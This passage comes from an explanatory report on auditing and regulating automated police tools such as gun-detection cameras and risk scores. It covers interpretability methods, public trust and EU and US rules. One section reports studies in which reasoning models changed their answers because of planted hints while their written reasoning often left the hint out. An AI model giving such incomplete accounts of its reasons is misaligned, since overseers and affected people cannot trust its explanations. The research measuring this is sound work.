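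Synthetic data is therefore most useful for preparing an audit. Outside researchers can write and correct their tests on invented records, and a cleared auditor can then run the finished tests on the real records and return only the totals. Casper and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which auditors first practise on a mock model and mock data. The totals would not show a false entry in one person's file, so anyone who suspects one would still need the cleared auditor to open that file.

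## Can interpretability methods show why the system acted?

Even with the whole model and the right files, an auditor may be unable to tell a detained person why the software flagged him. Interpretability methods are meant to answer that question by making a model's behaviour understandable to people. They work well for simple models built on records, but none yet reliably explains a single alert from the neural networks in gun-detection cameras. For those networks, an auditor usually learns more by changing something in the picture and running the model again.

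### Three meanings of "why"

Suppose a gun detector flags a student holding out a packet of crisps, and his lawyer asks why. She may want to know which parts of the picture and which calculations produced the score, or whether a different fact, such as his arm being by his side, would have changed the output. Or she may be asking whether the ground for the alert was lawful, so that police could act on it.

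Interpretability methods can help establish what caused a model's output and how different inputs would have changed it, because these are facts about the model, but they cannot settle whether acting on the output was lawful. If tests established that an outstretched arm raised the score, a judge would still have to decide whether an outstretched arm is a good reason to send armed police. A court can also settle the legal question without answering the technical ones, as Denise Green's appeal showed.

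People easily mistake an answer about causes for an answer about what-ifs, and the most popular kind of explanation invites that mistake.

### How feature attribution divides the credit

A feature attribution explains a model's output by giving each input a share of the credit for it. For a risk score, it might read "earlier arrests +0.3, age +0.2, steady job −0.1". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a widely used version, SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payout.

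The calculation adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each input the average change that its arrival makes to the output. For input *i* in a model with *n* inputs, the credit is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

S is a group of inputs that does not include *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and f(S) is the output when only those inputs are present. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The fraction with the factorials (3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1) is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

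Two hypothetical gun detectors use the same two inputs: whether the object looks like a gun (A) and whether the person's posture looks aggressive (B). Each raises an alert when its output is above 0.4. Model 1 outputs 1 only if both inputs are present, and model 2 outputs their average.

| Inputs present | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0 | 0.5 |
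| Both | 1 | 1 |

A student's picture contains both, so both models output 1 and raise an alert. With two inputs, each of the two possible orders counts for half. The credit for posture is therefore:

Model 1: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5

Model 2: ½ × (0.5 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

The object also gets 0.5 in both models, so the student would receive the same explanation from either, with half the output attributed to the object and half to the posture. Without the posture, model 1 outputs 0 and raises no alert, while model 2 outputs 0.5, which is above 0.4, and still sends the alert. If the school runs model 1, the student can argue that police came because of how he was standing. That argument is wrong if the school runs model 2, and his lawyer couldn't tell from the explanation which model it runs.

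Even a correctly calculated Shapley value does not answer the lawyer's question about one particular change to one particular picture, because it is an average over many combinations of inputs, most of which never occurred. *IDP-PGFE* (2022), a fusion-physics paper that uses SHAP, emphasizes that the value is not the change in the prediction from removing a feature.

The credits are harder to calculate for real models. A camera frame cannot lack a posture, so someone must choose what to substitute for it, and the credits depend on that choice. The number of combinations also doubles with every input, so a model with 43 inputs, as many as the full version of Catalonia's prison score, has about 8.8 trillion. Software therefore often estimates the credits from a sample of combinations or uses a particular model's structure to simplify the calculation, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value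 feature attributions* (2022) describes several such methods.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem extends well beyond contrived examples. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between this output and the average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which people often apply to images.

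The theorem also requires that the input in question vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and that some baseline cases lie outside the narrow range of values that the question is about. The model must come from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the case in question and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size are flexible enough.

Suppose someone uses only the credits to decide whether a slightly higher value of one input would raise the score or lower it. Let *p* be the chance of a correct verdict when it would raise the score and *q* the chance when it would lower it, each for the least favourable model in the family. The theorem states:

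p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so the credits alone guarantee nothing better than chance. The same is true when they are used to tell whether the input matters at all. The two gun detectors above only illustrate the problem, because the theorem does not cover their yes-or-no inputs.

A model with a single input shows what information is lost. Suppose a risk score depends only on a person's number of arrests. A man with three arrests scores 0.6, which is also the average score in the baseline. Completeness then requires his arrests to receive a credit of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, although a fourth arrest might raise his score to 0.9. If the developer changed how the model scored people with ten arrests, the average would change and so would this man's credit, even though the model still scored everyone with about three arrests exactly as before.

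This result describes the worst case, and attributions can be reliable when more is known about the model. If the model simply adds up points, the credits are a reliable guide, but anyone who has the list of points doesn't need them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary neural networks, training ten on each of eight standard datasets of tables and pictures. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on both questions. On simple tables, cruder methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did better.

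Bilodeau and colleagues found the right answers by making 20 copies of each case, varying one input across them and running the model on each copy. An auditor with query access can do the same without using an attribution method. Testing 43 inputs this way takes 860 runs for one case, a trivial amount of computing for a score based on records.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, usually the smallest one, that would have changed the output. An example is "With one fewer arrest, you would not have been flagged." Anyone who can rerun the logged decision with that change can check the explanation.

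This test also distinguishes the two gun detectors that feature attribution could not. Removing either the object or the posture prevents model 1's alert, but model 2's output falls below 0.4 only when both are removed. An investigator who removed one input at a time would find that model 2 still issued an alert and might wrongly conclude that neither input mattered. The test therefore has to include combinations of inputs, which is laborious when there are hundreds.

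A true counterfactual can still mislead if other true ones are left out. The alert from model 1 has two correct explanations, because the student would have been left alone if he had held a different object or if he had stood differently. This is another reason to let the affected person choose which changes to test, as Stewart proposes. The vendor should report all the results, including those where the change made no difference.

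With pictures, the smallest change that alters the result is often useless as an explanation. In the earlier example, the umbrella's score crossed the threshold after a barely visible change in brightness. Reporting that change would be accurate but would give a court no reason it could weigh. Larger edits are easier to understand, but their effects are harder to isolate. Lowering an arm in a photograph also alters the shadows and uncovers whatever was behind it, so a changed score might come from any of these. Restaging the scene with the same camera at the same hour avoids crude editing, but the light and the pose will never match perfectly.

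Records allow cleaner tests because a clerk can change one entry without changing the others. But the changed record may describe someone unlikely to exist, as journalists found when they tested Rotterdam's welfare model.

### Heat maps

A heat map is a feature attribution for a picture. The software calculates how much each pixel supposedly contributed to the score and colours the most influential areas red. Heat maps appeal to people without technical training because they can quickly see whether the red area covers the object or the wall behind it.

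The colours depend on choices that the viewer cannot see. Integrated Gradients, for instance, starts from a baseline picture, often a completely black one, and moves in small steps to the real picture. At each step it calculates every pixel's gradient, or effect on the score. A pixel's credit is:

(brightness in the picture − brightness in the baseline) × average gradient along the way

If a pixel is black in both the picture and the baseline, the difference is zero and the pixel gets no credit, however much it affects the model's output. A map of a black pistol could therefore leave the darkest parts of the gun blank and colour the wall around it. A white baseline would give credit to those dark pixels but none to white ones. Each map is correct by its own definition, but a jury shown only one would not learn that the other exists.

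Bilodeau and colleagues found that all five methods they tried, including the cruder ones, were comparable to random guessing on pictures. They tested ten individual pixels from each picture, but people read a heat map by its larger patches. A map might therefore be better at showing that the model responded to the region around a hand than at showing which pixels mattered. They didn't test this possibility, but their results are a good reason not to rely on a map's fine detail.

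Even a reliable map would show only which part of an image influenced the system, not what about that part mattered. For example, a red patch over Taki Allen's hand and the crisp bag would fit both the investigators' explanation of the Kenwood alert and Omnilert's.

### Tracing the computation inside a network

A more ambitious approach, mechanistic interpretability, looks inside the network for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that each carry out a particular task. To test whether a part matters, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy that part's internal values from one run into the other. With a gun detector, they could run the disputed picture and a version with an empty hand, then copy one part's values from the empty-hand run into the disputed picture's run. If the gun score drops sharply, that part helped cause the alert.

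Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour under study. They cite no source for the figure, so it is best read as experts' rough estimate. It applies only to behaviours that researchers picked out for study, not to everything a network does.

A wrongly detained person needs to know why the system made a mistake, and the explanation may lie in the part of its behavior that interpretability methods leave unexplained. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its successes. One of their tests used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sentences such as "Anna and Tom were at the station, and Tom gave the ticket to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The circuits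 matched the model on 97.3–99.5% of the sentences it completed correctly but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Since the test allowed only the two names, a circuit that failed to reproduce a mistake gave the right answer, so someone studying that circuit would not have seen the error.

The gap was smaller on some other tasks, and in one case a circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues put back 63 components that the best-known circuit for the name task had left out, the share of errors it reproduced on new sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss on correct answers. So researchers can find the causes of errors if they look for them. None of this work involved gun detectors, but a false alert is an error, and it would be risky to explain one with a circuit that researchers had checked only on correct alerts.

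Some methods trace a replacement model instead of the original network. *Circuit Tracing* describes how researchers swap parts of a language model for more readable components, trained to imitate them, and then follow the computation through the replacement. But two networks can compute the same answers in different ways. As Barez and colleagues point out, failing to find a mechanism in the replacement does not prove that the original lacks it. An auditor who found no component that responded to skin colour in the replacement could not conclude that the real detector was unbiased. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites two further reasons for caution. One common tool for extracting readable features gets similar scores on trained and untrained networks, and it extracts different features when researchers retrain it on the same model and data.

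The study of circuits began with image networks, but Barez and colleagues report that large-scale work on modern versions of the convolutional networks common in image recognition remains limited. Most detailed analyses of circuits concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). Software can now locate a circuit automatically, but the work is still slow because people have to work out what the circuit's parts do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues gave AI agents this task on 84 partly artificial circuits. They found the agents promising, with reliable validation as the main obstacle.

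For now, tracing is more useful for suggesting experiments than as evidence of why a system acted. If an auditor used it to find a part of the network that seemed to respond to outstretched arms, they could stage pictures with arms in different positions and check whether the alerts changed with the position.

The survey by Barez and colleagues also contains a measure that a court could apply to any explanation, whatever method produced it. Ask people to predict the model's output on new cases, with and without the explanation, and subtract:

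usefulness = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

If lawyers who had read an explanation of one alert could predict 85% of the detector's responses to new pictures, and lawyers who hadn't could predict 60%, the explanation would score 25 percentage points. (These figures are invented.) The explanation "half the object, half the posture" would do badly on a picture with the object but not the posture, because readers couldn't tell whether to expect an alert. The measure identifies explanations that people find convincing but that don't help them predict the detector's responses.

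### When the system writes out its reasons

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some can also process images. If an agency used one to review alerts, the model would produce a plain-English explanation with every decision. A lawyer could read the explanation without an expert's help, but it might omit factors that influenced the decision.

Researchers measure such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in an earlier study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025.

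Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. When the hint suggested which answer the user favoured, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. The type of training and the model family predicted how often models acknowledged hints better than size did, so an agency could not assume that a larger model would give fuller reasons.

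These models write a long working text and then a shorter answer, and an agency that saved only the answer would lose most of the evidence. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers.

The exact rates are uncertain. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Examination questions with planted hints also differ greatly from a dispatcher's report or a blurred photograph. Still, police work is full of hints that could influence a model in the same way. A model reviewing a picture might be swayed by the detector's score of 0.83 or a caller's mention of a gun, then write an explanation that discusses only the object's shape.

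One remedy would be to check the model's written reasons against its internal computation, but *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reports that fully tracing long reasoning takes a lot of computing power. A less demanding test is to remove the score or the caller's remark and run the model again. If the verdict changes and the original written reasons never mentioned the removed information, those reasons were incomplete.

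### The case for using only glass-box models

All these methods try to explain a model after it is built. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2024) argue for avoiding that need. If criminal justice uses AI at all, they write, it should use models that people can follow from input to output, and the government should have to justify any exception with strong evidence.

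They separate the demand for a readable model from the demand for disclosure, because disclosing a neural network would not make it readable. A vendor could also explain one person's score clearly while withholding the full model, so that nobody could test its accuracy. They want both a readable model and an evaluation that outsiders can repeat.

Garrett and Rudin argue that complex models are not more accurate than simple ones on tabular data, meaning records that fit into rows and columns, such as ages and numbers of convictions. Judges have often accepted secret software on the assumption that complex models are more accurate. Garrett and Rudin's best example is a rule for predicting whether someone will be rearrested within two years. It predicts rearrest only for people with more than three earlier crimes, men aged 18 to 20, and people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier crimes.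 They report that a model this simple predicted as well as COMPAS, the program in Eric Loomis's case, which is said to use up to 137 inputs.

The proposed reason for this result is that rearrest depends heavily on chance. When no model can predict an outcome well, many models do about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin co-wrote most of the comparisons that she and Garrett cite, but not the study of COMPAS by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. A simple model that matches a complex one may still predict poorly. For instance, Catalonia's points for violent reoffending are easy to read but were usually wrong about the prisoners they rated high.

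In a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, machine learning cut the jail population by 42% compared with existing decisions about whom to detain, with no increase in crime. R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* cites the result as a sign of what better predictions could achieve. Supporters of complex models can cite it too, but because the reported gain is over existing decisions, it does not show that a simple model would have done worse than a complex one.

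A readable rule helps people contest its predictions. A 30-year-old man with three earlier crimes falls just below the rule's limit. If a clerk enters one of them twice, the rule predicts his rearrest, and he can show both that the record is wrong and that the mistake changed the result. A 19-year-old man with no record can see that the rule flags him for his age and sex alone. No interpretability method could settle whether the state may treat him differently from a woman of the same age, but the readable rule makes clear that this is the question for a judge.

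### Cameras and vendors

The strongest objection concerns cameras, because a gun detector starts from millions of pixels and nobody can write a short rule for telling from them whether an object is a gun or an umbrella. Garrett and Rudin accept that neural networks are currently the best technique for pictures, sound and large bodies of text. They reply that designers can still make such networks more readable, and cite a 2019 bird-recognition system that was as accurate as its black-box counterparts. It identified a red-bellied woodpecker and showed which features had led to that result, such as the bird's bright red cap.

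A similar gun detector might show a reviewer which part of the student's picture it had matched to the grip of a pistol. If it was the fold of a crisp packet, the reviewer could reject the alert in seconds. But success with bird photographs doesn't establish that the design would work on a distant object about 45 pixels wide in poor light. And although the reviewer would see what the network had matched, the calculation behind the match would be as complicated as in any other network.

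For cameras, then, a strict rule could mean giving up the most accurate detectors. It is also less necessary there, because a person can check the image and a search soon shows whether there was a gun. Nobody can check a risk score of 0.8 by looking at the person it describes. An agency could let a neural network flag possible guns and still require written rules for what happens next, such as who must confirm the object and what the dispatcher tells officers. Those rules would be easier to contest than the network. They would also protect someone whom police handcuff and release without charge, who might never benefit from a right limited to criminal cases.

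Another objection is that transparency would drive vendors away. A Pennsylvania appeals court accepted a version of this argument in a dispute over DNA software, reasoning that nobody could market the program if it were available for free. The concern is reasonable, particularly for a short rule, because once one city publishes it, every other city can copy it without paying.

R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, agrees that broad transparency rules for private companies would harm competition. But it argues that a government buying software may set its own terms, like any other customer, and has constitutional duties that ordinary customers don't. It proposes that courts use open-source sentencing software, with the code, weights and anonymised training data open to the public. It concedes that the government would probably pay more at first, because it would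 in effect be buying the algorithm instead of renting it, though charitable funding and outside contributors might offset some of the cost.

Garrett and Rudin add that protecting innovation does not clearly justify a company hiding how accurate its product is. They mention New York's DNA program FST, which the city stopped using after the court-ordered inspection of its code. Little is lost when a vendor leaves the market because its product fails inspection. The harder case is a good product whose maker would leave rather than allow inspection, and neither publication measures how often that would happen.

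The risk is probably greater for camera software, which costs more to develop and which someone might study to learn how to carry a gun past it. A city buying a risk score has less to worry about, because it can commission a simple one from a university, as Catalonia did, and nobody can change their age or past convictions to cheat a published rule.

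## What can the public find out, and what does the law require before use?

A published rule also helps people who never go to court. Most residents of a city with a threat-assessment model will never face an officer because of an alert, but they pay for the model, walk past its cameras and elect the officials who bought it. To judge whether the police should have it, they need to know what it does, how often it is wrong and what happens to people when it is. Residents seldom learn this from lawsuits, because a case can end in a settlement or depend on what the officers believed.

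### How opacity can weaken legitimacy

*Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, a philosophical paper, argues that opaque algorithms make police and courts less trustworthy and therefore less legitimate, and that this can happen even when the algorithms are fair and more accurate than people.

The argument starts from dependence. Because the state has a monopoly on force, people have to rely on the police for security whether they want to or not. On the paper's account, a police force fully deserves their trust only if it meets three conditions:

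- It is competent at the work people rely on it to do.
- Its rules, supervision and incentives lead officers to act as people rely on them to, so that good conduct isn't a matter of luck.
- It gives people adequate reason to believe that it is competent and well run.

The Rampart scandal in Los Angeles illustrates why supervision matters as well as character. It implicated as many as 70 officers in crimes that included stealing cocaine from evidence lockers, and the police department's own inquiry found supervision inadequate. The paper argues that this weakness would have made the department less trustworthy even if no officer had taken advantage of it.

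Opacity mainly affects people's reasons for trust. Suppose residents suspect that software sends patrols to Black neighbourhoods because officers made biased arrests there in the past. If the police can't show how the vendor collected and labelled its data, they can't answer the residents, who then have less reason to trust them even if the suspicion is false. Anyone could compare the results for different groups without opening the software, but similar results can hide unfair treatment. Leaving school early might raise a man's risk score, even though he left because the schools open to Black children were worse. This is a good reason to look inside a score built from personal records, but it is less relevant to a gun detector, which receives only a picture.

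Social scientists call an authority legitimate when people regard it as proper and just. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people who saw authorities this way were more likely to report obeying the law and asking the authorities for help. A loss of trust can lead to further loss, because police solve fewer crimes when witnesses stop coming forward, and people have less trust in a less effective force. Philosophers use the word for whether the authority's power is justified, whatever people think of it. One theory, public reason, requires officials to justify coercion on grounds that any reasonable person could accept, so an officer can't meet this requirement by saying only that the computer flagged someone.

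The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people have no reason to trust a system because it is opaque. People can reasonably trust a system they don't understand if independent experts have tested it, and the paper's main remedy, regular audits by outside experts, depends on this. The argument is therefore stronger against software that nobody independent has examined than against software that is merely complicated. Researchers can also test the argument's prediction that people will trust the police less when software makes the decisions.

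### What survey experiments found

Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, asked 642 UK residents to read about a police decision. The officer relied either on experience or on a new algorithm, and decided either to stop and search some men or to send extra patrols to a crime hotspot. The decision then succeeded or failed. This table gives the average trust in the decision, on a scale where 0 is the overall average and a typical answer lies about 0.8 above or below it:

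| Decision | Officer's experience | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and search | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Extra patrols in a hotspot | 0.19 | −0.41 |

The algorithm reduced trust in the police considerably when used for patrols but hardly at all when used for stop and search. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public knows about racial bias in stop and search and may be more open to software there. They write in their abstract that algorithmic decisions seemed less fair, but their results show no significant overall difference in perceived fairness.

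Success affected trust more than the method did. Trust was 0.46 higher after a success than after a failure, but only 0.31 higher when decisions were based on officers' experience than when they were based on the algorithm. Participants also thought successful decisions were less biased, although finding something on a man doesn't show why the officer chose him. Those who read about a successful algorithm supported police algorithms in general more than those who read about a failed one. A vendor that publicizes its successes but not its false alerts may therefore gain public support without showing that its product works well.

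In every version, an officer carried out the decision, and the only result of a failed search was that nothing was found. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how people would react to a false alert that led to a teenager being handcuffed.

A larger American experiment fits the legitimacy argument less well. For *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,198 adults between November 2021 and January 2022. Participants read that either their local sheriff or the FBI was considering an AI tool, either to predict crime or to detect misconduct by officers. On a five-point scale, they trusted the sheriff 0.27 points more than the FBI to use it responsibly. Republicans favoured the sheriff by about 0.6 points, while strong Democrats slightly favoured the FBI. Whether the tool was aimed at the public or the police made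 no overall difference.

Some participants also read that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. This made no detectable difference to their trust, which should have fallen if people judged the police by evidence of competence. The result suggests that voters may not punish an agency for being unprepared, which is a reason to have someone else check that the agency is ready before it starts using the tool. It doesn't affect the philosophical claim that an incompetent agency lacks justification for its power.

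Neither experiment compared a secret system with an open one. A small study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), came closer by giving participants different types of explanation. It found no major differences in how appropriately they trusted the system. One participant rejected the idea altogether because "you cannot train a system to do policing". *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites a similar finding that community members were more likely than experts to question the core purpose of a crime-mapping application. People with these objections need to know why the police want the system and what officers do with its output, which a better explanation of the score would not tell them.

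### What people can look up today

Several governments publish registers of the algorithms their agencies use. *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*, by Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, explains that the level of detail varies widely. New York City's directory gives little more than each tool's name, its purpose and a short description, while Canada requires disclosure of the source code for government-owned AI. US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory.

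The UK launched a standard form for register entries in 2021. It was still voluntary in early 2022, when Zilka and colleagues interviewed ten people from police organisations and six from companies about it. Most agreed openness was important, but the police wanted exemptions for sensitive work. One interviewee warned that forces might apply these unevenly, as they already did with freedom of information requests. Another thought that publishing an outline early could "save a lot of hard work" by bringing out objections before a force had built the tool. All the interviewees had volunteered, so other officers may be less keen.

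A register entry describes a tool, not individual incidents. Parents could learn from it that a school uses gun detection, but not that police had searched the wrong boy the week before. They would have to request records to find that out, and Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* explains why such requests often don't give people access to the software. The US Freedom of Information Act covers only records that a federal agency controls, and a vendor that licenses software to an agency often keeps control of the code. Exemptions also protect trade secrets and law enforcement files. Some governments promise vendors that they will not treat the software as an ordinary public record. Many state laws follow the federal model, so a request to a local police force can meet the same obstacles.

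Contracts and budgets are usually easier to obtain. They show what an agency paid and what the vendor promised, but seldom how the system performed. Body-camera footage can show who drew a weapon, how long the handcuffs stayed on and sometimes what the dispatcher said over the radio. It normally starts after the alert, so it leaves out the score and any earlier review. Rules about releasing it vary between American states. Inspectors general have uncovered much more, as in Chicago and after Kenwood, because they can demand an agency's internal documents. But they investigate only a few of the systems in use, often after something has gone wrong.

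### A public report on every automated use of force

In 2003, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew members. The Knight Institute recounts that NASA received dozens of requests for records, but requesters could not get those held by its main shuttle contractor. The public still learned the cause because an investigation board with access to the evidence published its findings.

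In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board routinely investigates civil aviation crashes independently of the airline, the manufacturer and the aviation regulator. The manufacturer contributes data and engineers, but the board reaches its own conclusions and publishes the report. International rules make preventing accidents the sole purpose of such an investigation and call for a preliminary report within 30 days.

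A comparable report on an automated use of force would need these entries:

| Entry | What readers could learn |
|---|---|
| Input | What picture, sound or record did the system receive? |
| Version | Which model and settings were running, and has the vendor changed them since? |
| Score and threshold | How close did the system come to raising no alert? |
| Review | Who checked the alert, what could they see, and what did they decide? |
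| Message to officers | What did the dispatcher say, and did anyone call the alert unconfirmed? |
| Force and outcome | What did the officers or the machine do, and what did a search find? |
| Past false alerts | How often had the system been wrong before, at this site and elsewhere? |

The entries are most useful together. If the score was 0.61 and the threshold was 0.60, a slightly higher threshold might have prevented the alert. If the score was 0.99, changing the threshold would probably not have helped, so the vendor should look at the model. If reviewers had rejected the alert, the way people passed it on needs fixing most urgently. After Kenwood, the public learned a lot about the review and the call to police, but the vendor kept the picture private, and the score that became public was an allegation in the students' lawsuit.

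A false police alert is easier to hide than a plane crash, because it can end with an officer removing the handcuffs and driving away. The agency would therefore need a legal duty to report every case in which someone was restrained or had a gun pointed at them after an alert. NASA also collects confidential reports of near misses in aviation. The equivalent in policing would be an alert that reviewers cancelled just before officers acted on it, which could expose a fault without anyone being hurt.

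Publication can cause harm, because the picture may show a child and details of what the camera missed could help an attacker. Aviation offers a partial solution: the safety board publishes transcripts of cockpit recordings but withholds the sound. Police could likewise describe the picture in a published report and give the original to the person in it.

Lawsuits pose a harder conflict. American law bars the board's own reports from damages cases, which keeps a safety inquiry from becoming a contest over blame, but litigants can generally use the facts its investigators gather. The same division would suit police alerts. Someone whom police handcuffed by mistake could use the log and the dispatch recording in court, and investigators could still give a frank opinion about the cause.

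### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties that apply before and during use, unlike incident reports, which come after the harm. The strictest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. An annex lists many of these by purpose, including remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, and several police uses, such as assessing someone's risk of offending or of becoming a victim.

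| Duty for high-risk systems | What it requires | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system records events automatically, and the user keeps the logs for at least six months. | A lawsuit may start later than that. |
| Human oversight | Trained people can interpret, override and stop the system. Two people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. | National or EU law can lift the two-person rule for police. |
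| Impact assessment | Before first use, a public body describes who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and how they can complain. | The results go to a regulator. |
| Explanation | A person seriously affected by a decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. | Other laws can restrict the right. |
| Registration | An EU database lists the system. | Police entries go into a section closed to the public. |

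The closed section is a large exception for automated enforcement. Regulators can read the entries, so the police still face some supervision, but residents can't use the database to find out which risk scores their local force has bought. The name and general purpose of a risk score seem to need less protection than an undercover investigation, where secrecy is easy to defend.

Another gap is that no entry in the annex clearly covers software that looks for weapons in camera images. A vendor could argue that its product assesses objects and not people, as Baltimore County's school system says of its alerts. If a person's posture affects the score, a regulator might have grounds to disagree, but the answer would depend on how the vendor described the product's purpose and who used it. Gun detection software could therefore escape duties that apply to much slower risk scores, even though it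 is the system most likely to send armed officers to a school.

Most of the high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the annex, according to the National Law Review. The delay gives companies and regulators time to prepare, but it also lets agencies keep buying systems without the logs that a later dispute would need. Some bans already apply, including one on using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime.

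### What US federal agencies must do

The United States has no equivalent law. Instead, Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, governs how federal agencies manage their own AI. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Uses presumed to be high-impact include risk assessments of individuals and biometric identification by law enforcement.

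For such uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators and provide human oversight. People affected by a decision should have a way to appeal. These requirements address the failures at Kenwood, where staff training was poor and a cancelled alert still led to a search. But the memorandum would not have applied there because it doesn't bind county police or school districts.

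Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system, unless a senior official granted a waiver. Outsiders now have to judge compliance largely from inventories and waiver summaries that the agencies write. An inventory entry can show that an agency has finished its impact assessment, but readers can't tell from it whether the tests resembled real conditions or what the agency did about bad results.

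Local governments can obtain some of the same protections through their contracts. The Knight Institute proposes that agencies consider a bidder's openness as well as its price and make data-sharing a condition of the sale. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* suggests a law that would let police and courts buy only systems that outsiders can audit. A law has an advantage over a single city's contract because a vendor can more easily give up one demanding customer than every police force in a state.

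### Laws on the machines themselves

These duties all concern how agencies use software, but some American lawmakers want to restrict what a robot may do to a person, however it makes its decisions. The most ambitious proposal, Massachusetts bill H.5444, would ban making, selling or operating armed robots, and using any robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain people.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *House No. 5444* broadly defines a robotic device as one that can move or fly and operates at a distance from its operator, whether it follows commands or responds to sensors. A remote-controlled drone would count as much as an autonomous one. "Weapon" is also defined broadly and covers irritants and impact projectiles as well as guns and explosives. A company that flew pepper-spray drones in a Massachusetts school would break the law unless an exception applied. The law would not cover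 the cameras at Kenwood, because they don't move around and the officers did the restraining.

According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, exceptions would let the police use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies involving an imminent threat. They would need a warrant where the constitution requires one, and would have to report periodically on their use of robots. People harmed by a violation could sue for damages or a court order. Someone restrained by a private security robot could therefore sue without having to prove a fault in its software.

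The bill has industry support, including from Boston Dynamics, which makes Spot. During the House debate, Representative Day cited a man arrested while preparing to attack a Tennessee substation with a drone bomb, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. His example concerns the danger of criminals arming drones rather than of police using them, which may help explain why the bill attracted so little opposition.

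The House passed the bill 155–1, and by June 2026 it was before the Senate's budget committee, with the formal session due to end on 31 July. Guariglia's claim on 30 November that Americans have no laws against armed police robots suggests that the bill had not become law by then. But the claim was too sweeping, because Ohio had banned drones carrying lethal weapons earlier that year.

Ohio also passed a law requiring police to get a warrant for a drone search whenever they would need one to search in person, with several exceptions, according to Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026). A ban on only lethal weapons would still allow drones that fire irritants or knock people down. EFF wants laws to cover both drones and ground robots and to address every kind of bodily harm. It also wants cities and states to stop buying armed machines.

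A New York City bill proposed in April 2026 would meet one of those demands but not another. It would ban police from using robots in any way likely to cause physical injury, but would not apply to drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. The police department's own policy already forbids arming its robots, but the department can rewrite that policy without asking the council, which it could not do with a law.

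International talks are unlikely to fill these gaps soon. Autonomous weapons were a leading subject at a UN conference on conventional weapons in November 2026, and Guariglia used the conference to draw attention to American policing. But the convention under which the talks were held covers armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A new protocol could limit armies' weapons without stopping police from buying similar ones.

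### Should police be allowed to use force remotely?

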